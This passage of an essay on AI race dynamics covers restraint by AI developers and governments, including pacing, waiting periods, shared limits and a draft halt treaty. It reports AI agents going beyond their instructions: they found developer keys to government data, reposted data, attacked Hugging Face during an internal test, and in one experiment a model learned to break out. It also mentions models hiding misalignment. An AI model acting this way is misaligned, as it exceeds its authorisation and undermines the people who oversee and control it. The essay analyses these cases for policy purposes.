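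Suppose capability and safety levels can each be anything from 0 to 1, and each team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. If nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, each of *n* teams will choose a safety level of 1/*n*. Two teams will therefore cause a disaster half the time, and five teams 80 per cent of the time. A team's precautions benefit it only if it wins, which is less likely when it has more rivals.

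More information increases the risk of disaster. If every team knows how capable all the teams are, the leading team's safety level can be no higher than its lead over the second team, which could otherwise overtake it. The lead averages 1/(*n* + 1), so the chance of disaster rises to about 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five. Less hostility between teams greatly reduces the risk. If each team valued a rival's safe victory half as much as its own, two teams without any information would take every precaution, and five would cause a disaster 60 per cent of the time.

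This may not count against inspections, which could help two countries in a trust dilemma, because inspectors would tell each country whether the other had stopped. The teams in the race model instead learn how close their rivals are while everyone keeps going. An evaluator who publishes how fast one company is improving gives competitors this kind of information. Publishing it may still be worthwhile, because the public needs it too, but it could frighten competitors into hurrying.

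In the model, the first team to finish wins everything and safety always slows a team down. The second assumption is too pessimistic for some precautions, since customers will pay for an AI system that does what they ask.

### What China is doing

When a government argues that someone else would build transformative AI anyway, it usually means China. In July 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that there was no race to AGI yet. Governments had invested relatively little in frontier systems, and researchers still moved between leading companies and countries. Many of the best models were also open-weight, and a country in a real race would be unlikely to give its models away.

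In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still found that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They saw nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The United States wasn't consistently behaving like a country in a race either, since it had repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. Like Ó hÉigeartaigh, they warned that the American narrative of a race could become self-fulfilling. President Trump's announcement that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" probably added to that risk.

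Two of the three also wrote the 2025 paper, so this isn't really independent confirmation. The evidence also comes from public sources, and a government that had decided to race might not announce it. But the data centres would be hard to hide, a point Katzke and Futerman make about an American project. So the lack of a visible crash programme is fairly good evidence about China's current plans, but not about what its leaders will decide after the next American breakthrough.

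The counterfactual argument could hold even if China never joined a race. Chinese companies sell AI for profit, as American ones do, and could reach superintelligence by gradually improving their products. So the argument also depends on how far behind the Chinese companies are.

By Amodei's and CAISI's estimates, the American lead is about six months and rarely more than a year, though it may be larger in some areas, such as cyberattacks. Comparisons of released models can also understate the lead, because companies sometimes hold back their best systems, as Anthropic did with its Mythos-class models.

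But if American companies stopped, superintelligence might be delayed by much more than the six-month gap. Chinese developers learn from American models, partly through distillation, and without new ones they would have to do more of the hard work themselves. York thought the American hydrogen bomb test had sped up the Soviet programme for a similar reason. On the other hand, Chinese companies would gain customers and perhaps a chance to lead, and their government might then invest more. Nobody has good evidence about which effect would be larger.

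### What one company's exit would change

If Anthropic left the frontier, its nearest replacements would be OpenAI and Google, which are also American. Both are close behind and would keep going, so superintelligence would probably be delayed by a few months at most. Anthropic's exit would matter even less to the competition with China, as long as the other American companies stayed ahead.

Carlsmith says he feels worse about the AI landscape when he imagines it without Anthropic, but adds that anyone imagining this should think about what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. Some would join its rivals, and might make them faster, more careful or both. Others would work on safety elsewhere. Rivals could also buy the computing power that Anthropic no longer needed.

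In the race model, one team's exit makes the others safer. With five hostile teams and no information, the chance of disaster falls from 80 to 75 per cent when one leaves. But the teams in the model are all alike. If the most careful company left, a careless one would be more likely to win, and that could easily outweigh the gain from having fewer rivals. People who think Anthropic is no more careful than its competitors should therefore be much keener for it to leave than people who trust it.

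Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, has given his personal view of when he would pause if he ran an AI company. He would continue, however capable the system was, if he had a strong enough case that it wasn't trying to take over the world. He would stop if the system could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In the large grey area between, he would consider what a pause could achieve. Announcing that the company was stopping because the work was unsafe might lead to serious regulation or persuade other companies to stop too, but people might instead laugh at the "doomers" and continue the race.

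This fits what Glover calls a spiral, in which each person who does something makes others more likely to do it. For example, when people lose confidence in a currency and sell it, its value falls, which leads others to sell. One company's exit might start a spiral of restraint, but Glover says it is hard to know in advance where spirals begin. Anthropic can also leave only once, so it has a reason to wait until people will take its exit seriously as a warning.

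If each company will stop only when it expects the others to follow, none will stop first. Karnofsky's test also depends on a political judgement by people whose company would lose a fortune if they decided to stop. Outsiders would find it hard to show that the judgement was wrong.

Carlsmith thinks Anthropic should perhaps at some point drop out alone and work only on advocacy, or on alignment research that it gives away. He wishes he were more confident that it would do so. A company that dropped out might still influence the others, because no developer wants to lose control of its own system. Rendall and colleagues note that during the Cold War America shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They expect countries to adopt good alignment methods wherever they come from. But if Anthropic dropped out, it would no longer have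 its own frontier models to study.

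## Forms of restraint and what each would protect

Dropping out of the race is the most drastic way for a developer to hold back, but not the only one. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Carlsmith separates what one developer or country can do by itself from what several must do together. A developer acting alone can drop out, which leaves its rivals as dangerous as before, or it can burn a lead, which means slowing down for safety while it is still ahead. The time it gains by burning a lead is limited to the length of that lead.

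The table divides restraint a little more finely.

| Form of restraint | Who can do it alone | Main cost | What it protects | What it may harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention | Any company or country | AI's benefits, and for a company its whole business | People who never agreed to the risk | Freedom, if a worse developer takes over |
| Conditional stop (building until some danger sign appears) | Any company or country | Nothing until the sign appears | The same people, if the developer notices in time | Public trust, if nobody can check the condition |
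| Pacing | A company for weeks, a leading country for months | Part of the lead | Time for safety work and public decisions | People waiting for medicines |
| Limits on release or use | A company for its models, a government for its own forces | Sales or military advantage | The public, from misuse | Equal access to AI |
| Agreed limits across companies or states | Nobody | Inspections, enforcement and perhaps secrets | Everyone, from all the developers who sign | Privacy, free research and the separation of powers |

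### The price of waiting

Carlsmith thinks giving up superintelligence permanently would be a serious mistake, and he doubts the world could stick to such a decision. He is much more favourable to a delay and offers a rough way to work out how long it should last.

About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 per cent. Carlsmith puts the risk that humanity destroys itself through something like nuclear war or an engineered pandemic at about 0.1 per cent a year. Suppose safe superintelligence would end both dangers. Another year of waiting is then worthwhile to someone who cares mainly about future generations if it cuts the risk of losing control of AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points, while someone who cares only about people alive now needs a cut of about 1 point. If the risk starts at 10 per cent, a year of research that brings it down to 9 is enough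 for either. Carlsmith thinks researchers could easily keep up that rate for several years, though maybe not for decades.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, counting only the interests of people alive today, would accept a delay of at most a few years after developers have the most advanced system they can make safely. On his reasoning, even a 99 per cent risk doesn't justify a long wait unless waiting makes the risk fall quickly. Carlsmith uses the same reasoning against campaigners who would lift a pause only after a formal proof of safety. He argues that the last small reductions in risk might take many years.

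These calculations assume that superintelligence would nearly eliminate death, which is a big assumption. They also count a death from cancer and a death from a company's gamble as equally bad, which people who object that nobody asked them about the gamble won't accept.

### Promises to stop

One form of restraint is a conditional stop. Amodei said that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that AI can be built safely. OpenAI made a similar promise on the same day in November. Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Neither promise specifies a test result or an incident that would trigger the stop.

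OpenAI has, however, stopped training twice after particular failures, first after the Hugging Face break-in and again in September, hours after it disclosed that agents searching federal websites had gone beyond their instructions. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes two of the cases. Some agents found developer keys for reaching Education Department data, and others took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. The agents don't appear to have exposed anything secret. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again as AI develops.

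So a company can stop, at least for a while, over a fairly minor incident. But an agent posting data where it shouldn't is much easier to notice than a system that hides its misalignment.

### Amodei's three steps and five principles

In his September essay, Amodei proposed pacing AI in three steps. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to check whether it was keeping its promises. Next, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. They would need help from governments, because some kinds of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance. Anthropic could take only the first step on its own, and it has begun to do so.

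*'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within a day. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, which sells to most of these companies, had dissented two days earlier.

The November essay turned the plan into five principles for legislation, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out:

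1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or use one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers examine each frontier model, and the government can block its release, training or internal use.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A significantly more capable model has to wait before it may help to improve later models.
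5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Amodei wants such a law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and he wants companies that comply with it to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees on both points but thinks that what Anthropic counts as the top in its race to the top is still "woefully inadequate".

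The second principle would give officials a proper legal basis for what the Commerce Department did in June using an export law. Amodei asks for a well-defined procedure to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid disputed judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so weak. He would still rather trust the government than let companies weigh the dangers of their own products.

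Lifland disagrees more with how Amodei would carry out the fifth principle. Amodei would block models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. Lifland would cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. A cap seems easier to enforce, because an inspector can measure how much computing a company's chips are doing, while the company and the regulator will argue about whether safety has improved enough. But a cap slows careful companies as much as careless ones.

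Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. Until a law requires pacing, it depends on what companies in America choose to do.

### What six weeks buys

Anthropic's most visible choice was to delay pretraining its next model from November to January. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) Amodei said the company needed the time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that the company would wait longer if necessary. Anthropic also set itself a rule that for 14 days after training any model that advances the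 frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. In the comments on StanislavKrym's post, a reader, Archimedes, asked whether the company had simply finished one round of pretraining and would now use its computing power for the later stages, as it might have done anyway. Another reader thought someone inside the company would expose a fake pause. Embedded evaluators could settle the question if Anthropic let them publish their findings.

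Even if the delay is entirely sincere, Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, because the rest of the research continues. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher than his model's estimate. Anthropic's staff and models can keep finding better methods during the six weeks, and the run that starts in January can use them.

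The 14-day rule does more if Anthropic keeps to it as AI takes over the research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect on when superintelligence arrives, and Lifland used the same model for two earlier milestones.

| Waiting period before a new model may do AI research | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay until superintelligence |
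|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 months | 126 days |
| 90 days | About 2 months | About 5 months | Not estimated |

(Lifland gives one range for 60 to 90 days, and the table splits it.)

The delays add up because each new model is held back in turn, but the total is limited because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. All the figures come from one forecasting model of AI progress, and Lifland says his are highly uncertain, so the agreement between the columns is no reason to trust them more.

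Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After the September essay, he thought Amodei wanted to slow down to about 50. After reading about the 14 days, he changed that to 85. Häggström himself wants to stop the car. Amodei called the rule an experiment and a small first step, but even the 60-day wait he proposes for everyone would gain only about four months, far short of the extra year or two he hopes for.

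### Limits on release and use

A developer can also build a system and keep it from other people, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. In late September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence at finishing tasks against its tendency to do things nobody had authorised.

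Withholding a model protects the public from customers who would misuse it. It does much less to prevent loss of control, because the developer can go on using the model internally, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during an internal test. Withholding may also increase the danger of a coup. Forethought's worry about a small group with sole access to the best AI applies to any company that keeps its best model to itself, even a cautious one. Amodei's first two principles therefore cover internal use as well as release.

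A government can limit what it does with AI without limiting how capable the AI is. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, start from the fear that powerful AI would let the United States shift the balance of power dramatically in its favour. Even if this is technically impossible, rival states that believe it may take extreme action to prevent it, so the United States would be safer if it could demonstrate that it wouldn't use AI to threaten them.

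This kind of restraint would mean giving up the part of the entente strategy in which democracies use military superiority to pressure autocracies. America wouldn't have to give up medicines, or even its lead. Such restraint would protect peace but do little for people who already live under a dictatorship.

The American government would keep the capability and promise not to use it, but it would have difficulty getting rivals to believe that promise. Soviet scientists didn't believe Nixon about biological weapons, even though he was giving up an arsenal. A rival might find the American promise more credible if no single official could order an attack. In February, however, the Pentagon was trying to remove the two remaining limits from its contract with Anthropic, and Chinese observers would have noticed.

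### Limits that companies would share

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They said that AI research might soon be automated, that progress could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition stops each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that a deliberate slowdown would need, but they didn't ask for the slowdown itself. Carlsmith calls this building the brakes, and he thinks the case for it is quite strong, because people can want brakes without having decided to use them.

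*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the number of people who had signed *Pacing the Frontier* at its launch. The total later passed 1,380. The signers included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. In a comment on a later version, Ilya Sutskever warned that the idea works only if it is international, and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

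The White House accord of 29 September was the closest the government came to a reply. Its voluntary terms cover how companies check their systems, and none would slow anyone down. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. A few days earlier Trump had told reporters that America wasn't going to be "putting on brakes".

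Two months later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed real limits. They want frontier companies to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The limits would loosen as safety techniques improved and people became more capable, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. Someone who worries about a president with an obedient superintelligence has a further reason to support the limits, since a less capable system would give the president less power.

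An agreed limit needs a number that everyone can measure. Pachocki suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the actual next word a probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10, and a better model that gives it 1 in 8 has a perplexity of 8. OpenAI published its own figures over several years, even though competitors can use them to see where it stands. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks perplexity is a much better measure than the amount of computing power, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently.

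Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's figures in return and offered to work on shared measures, but argued against using loss alone as a limit. Loss describes a model after pretraining, but the model learns to write code or solve scientific problems in the next stage, when it is trained with rewards (reinforcement learning). Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in what they can do. Companies could also game the measure, and a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

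That last objection is the most worrying, because a limit on loss alone could lead companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, the stage of training that has recently caused the most trouble. In Anthropic's experiment with flawed tasks, reinforcement learning taught the model to break out.

Anthropic had suggested other measures in September. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. These measures are closer to what people fear, but harder to compare between companies. A combination would probably be harder to game than any one number, but companies would have more to negotiate before they agreed on it.

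### Whether slowing down helps an autocracy

One company's delay hardly affects the competition with China, but a law or an agreement among American companies would slow all frontier AI development in the United States.

Amodei answers that America can adopt safety rules and keep its lead if it also has strong export controls and better protection against theft and distillation. By his own figures, this would work for some of what he wants. A 60-day waiting period would delay superintelligence by about four months, and the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so the leading companies could probably wait that long and stay ahead. They would fall behind if they took an extra year or two, unless export controls made the lead much longer or China slowed down too.

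Carlsmith thinks people who worry about AI safety have been too unwilling to admit that restraint can make democracies lose their lead. He doesn't set this danger aside, because he isn't certain enough of either view that would justify doing so. Some people think a permanent dictatorship couldn't be nearly as bad as extinction, and others think nobody will control superintelligence, so it hardly matters who builds it.

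In one of his examples, if a country builds superintelligence while its rival holds back, there is a 50 per cent chance of extinction, and otherwise the country leads the world. If the rival builds it first, the chance is 60 per cent, and otherwise the rival leads. If neither hurries, the chance falls to 10 per cent, and the balance of world power falls somewhere between those two outcomes.

Suppose extinction is worth 0, a world led by one's own country is worth 1, a world led by the rival is worth *t*, and the compromise is worth halfway between the last two. If the rival holds back, hurrying is worth 0.5 and holding back is worth 0.9 × (1 + *t*)/2, so holding back is better if *t* is more than 1/9. A country should therefore hold back as long as the rival does if it thinks a world led by the rival would be at least an eighth as good as one it led itself, but hurry if it thinks that world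 would be no better than extinction. If the rival is hurrying, both kinds of country should hurry, because holding back is then worth at most 0.4.

Restraint by one country therefore makes most sense as an offer it can withdraw. Trump and Xi took a small step in September, when they agreed to share information about AI's dangers. The White House has since set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents, but neither government has agreed to slow down.

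### Policing a global halt

The most detailed plan for a halt is a draft treaty from November 2025 in which America and China would lead a coalition to prevent superintelligence until people know how to build it safely. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, roughly a twentieth of what outsiders think OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2023. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, would have to keep them where inspectors could monitor them. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule wouldn't affect people's laptops. People could keep using existing AI systems. The treaty is one of the deals Lifland's group would like the two countries to negotiate.

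The treaty's drafters acknowledge that America would lose its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They also acknowledge that the treaty would create some new opportunities for authoritarian rule, though they think the present course creates more.

A liberal should find counting chips the easiest part to accept. A few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them, and big data centres are hard to hide. Inspecting a data centre is much like inspecting a chemical plant, and it threatens trade secrets more than personal privacy.

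Research is much harder to police. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If the leading developers stopped and that rate continued, a secret project with a tenth of their computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress would probably slow if most researchers stopped, but AI systems that do research could speed it up again.

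A halt of many years would have to stop research on algorithms, some of which takes only a whiteboard and a few chips. The draft treaty would make dangerous research illegal and rely on intelligence, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections to uncover it. Carlsmith thinks that being highly confident nobody was cheating, in one's own country or a rival's, would take a surveillance system that was "extremely scary in itself". A government would need to know what its scientists were reading, writing and saying to each other, and officials with that power could also use it on journalists.

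A domestic ban could be much less intrusive. Governments already forbid some weapons research, and they rely mostly on the threat of penalties rather than watching every laboratory. That works reasonably well when the government wants to enforce the law. But it doesn't reassure a rival who suspects that the government itself is running a secret project, as the Soviet government did with biological weapons.

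Carlsmith thinks controls on chips alone could hold for at least a few years, which is also when extra safety research would help most. Whether a few years is enough depends on how people use them. He hopes AI systems can do much of the alignment research quickly. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather use the time to make people more intelligent, so that they can solve a problem today's researchers can't. Carlsmith expects that to take more than a decade if it relies on changing human brains. The people most pessimistic about alignment therefore need the longest halt, which would require the most surveillance.

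Ending a halt safely could be as hard as enforcing it. An American regulator can approve aircraft without building any, and companies trust it with their secrets. America and China have no such neutral body. To judge whether a new American system was safe, international inspectors would need to know how it worked, and the American government would assume that the details would reach the Chinese government. The two countries could avoid this by sharing everything in a joint project, but then one organisation would control the most powerful AI in the world. Carlsmith's main worry about international restraint is that it tends to put AI into fewer hands, as would a coalition of democracies that enforced a halt through military dominance.

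If a country threw out its inspectors and started training again, the others would have to either accept it or threaten cyberattacks or bombing. Carlsmith suggests that countries might build their approved data centres in places that are easy to attack, so that everyone had something to lose. Some researchers hope that mutual sabotage could restrain the competitors without a treaty. Carlsmith thinks this looks dangerously unstable, partly because countries might learn to defend themselves.

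He also mentions ways to limit abuse, such as dividing oversight among independent bodies, publishing what they do, and making their powers expire unless governments renew them. Expiring powers would matter most to people who fear a permanent surveillance state. But every developer would also know when it could start again, whether or not anyone had learned how to make superintelligence safe by then.
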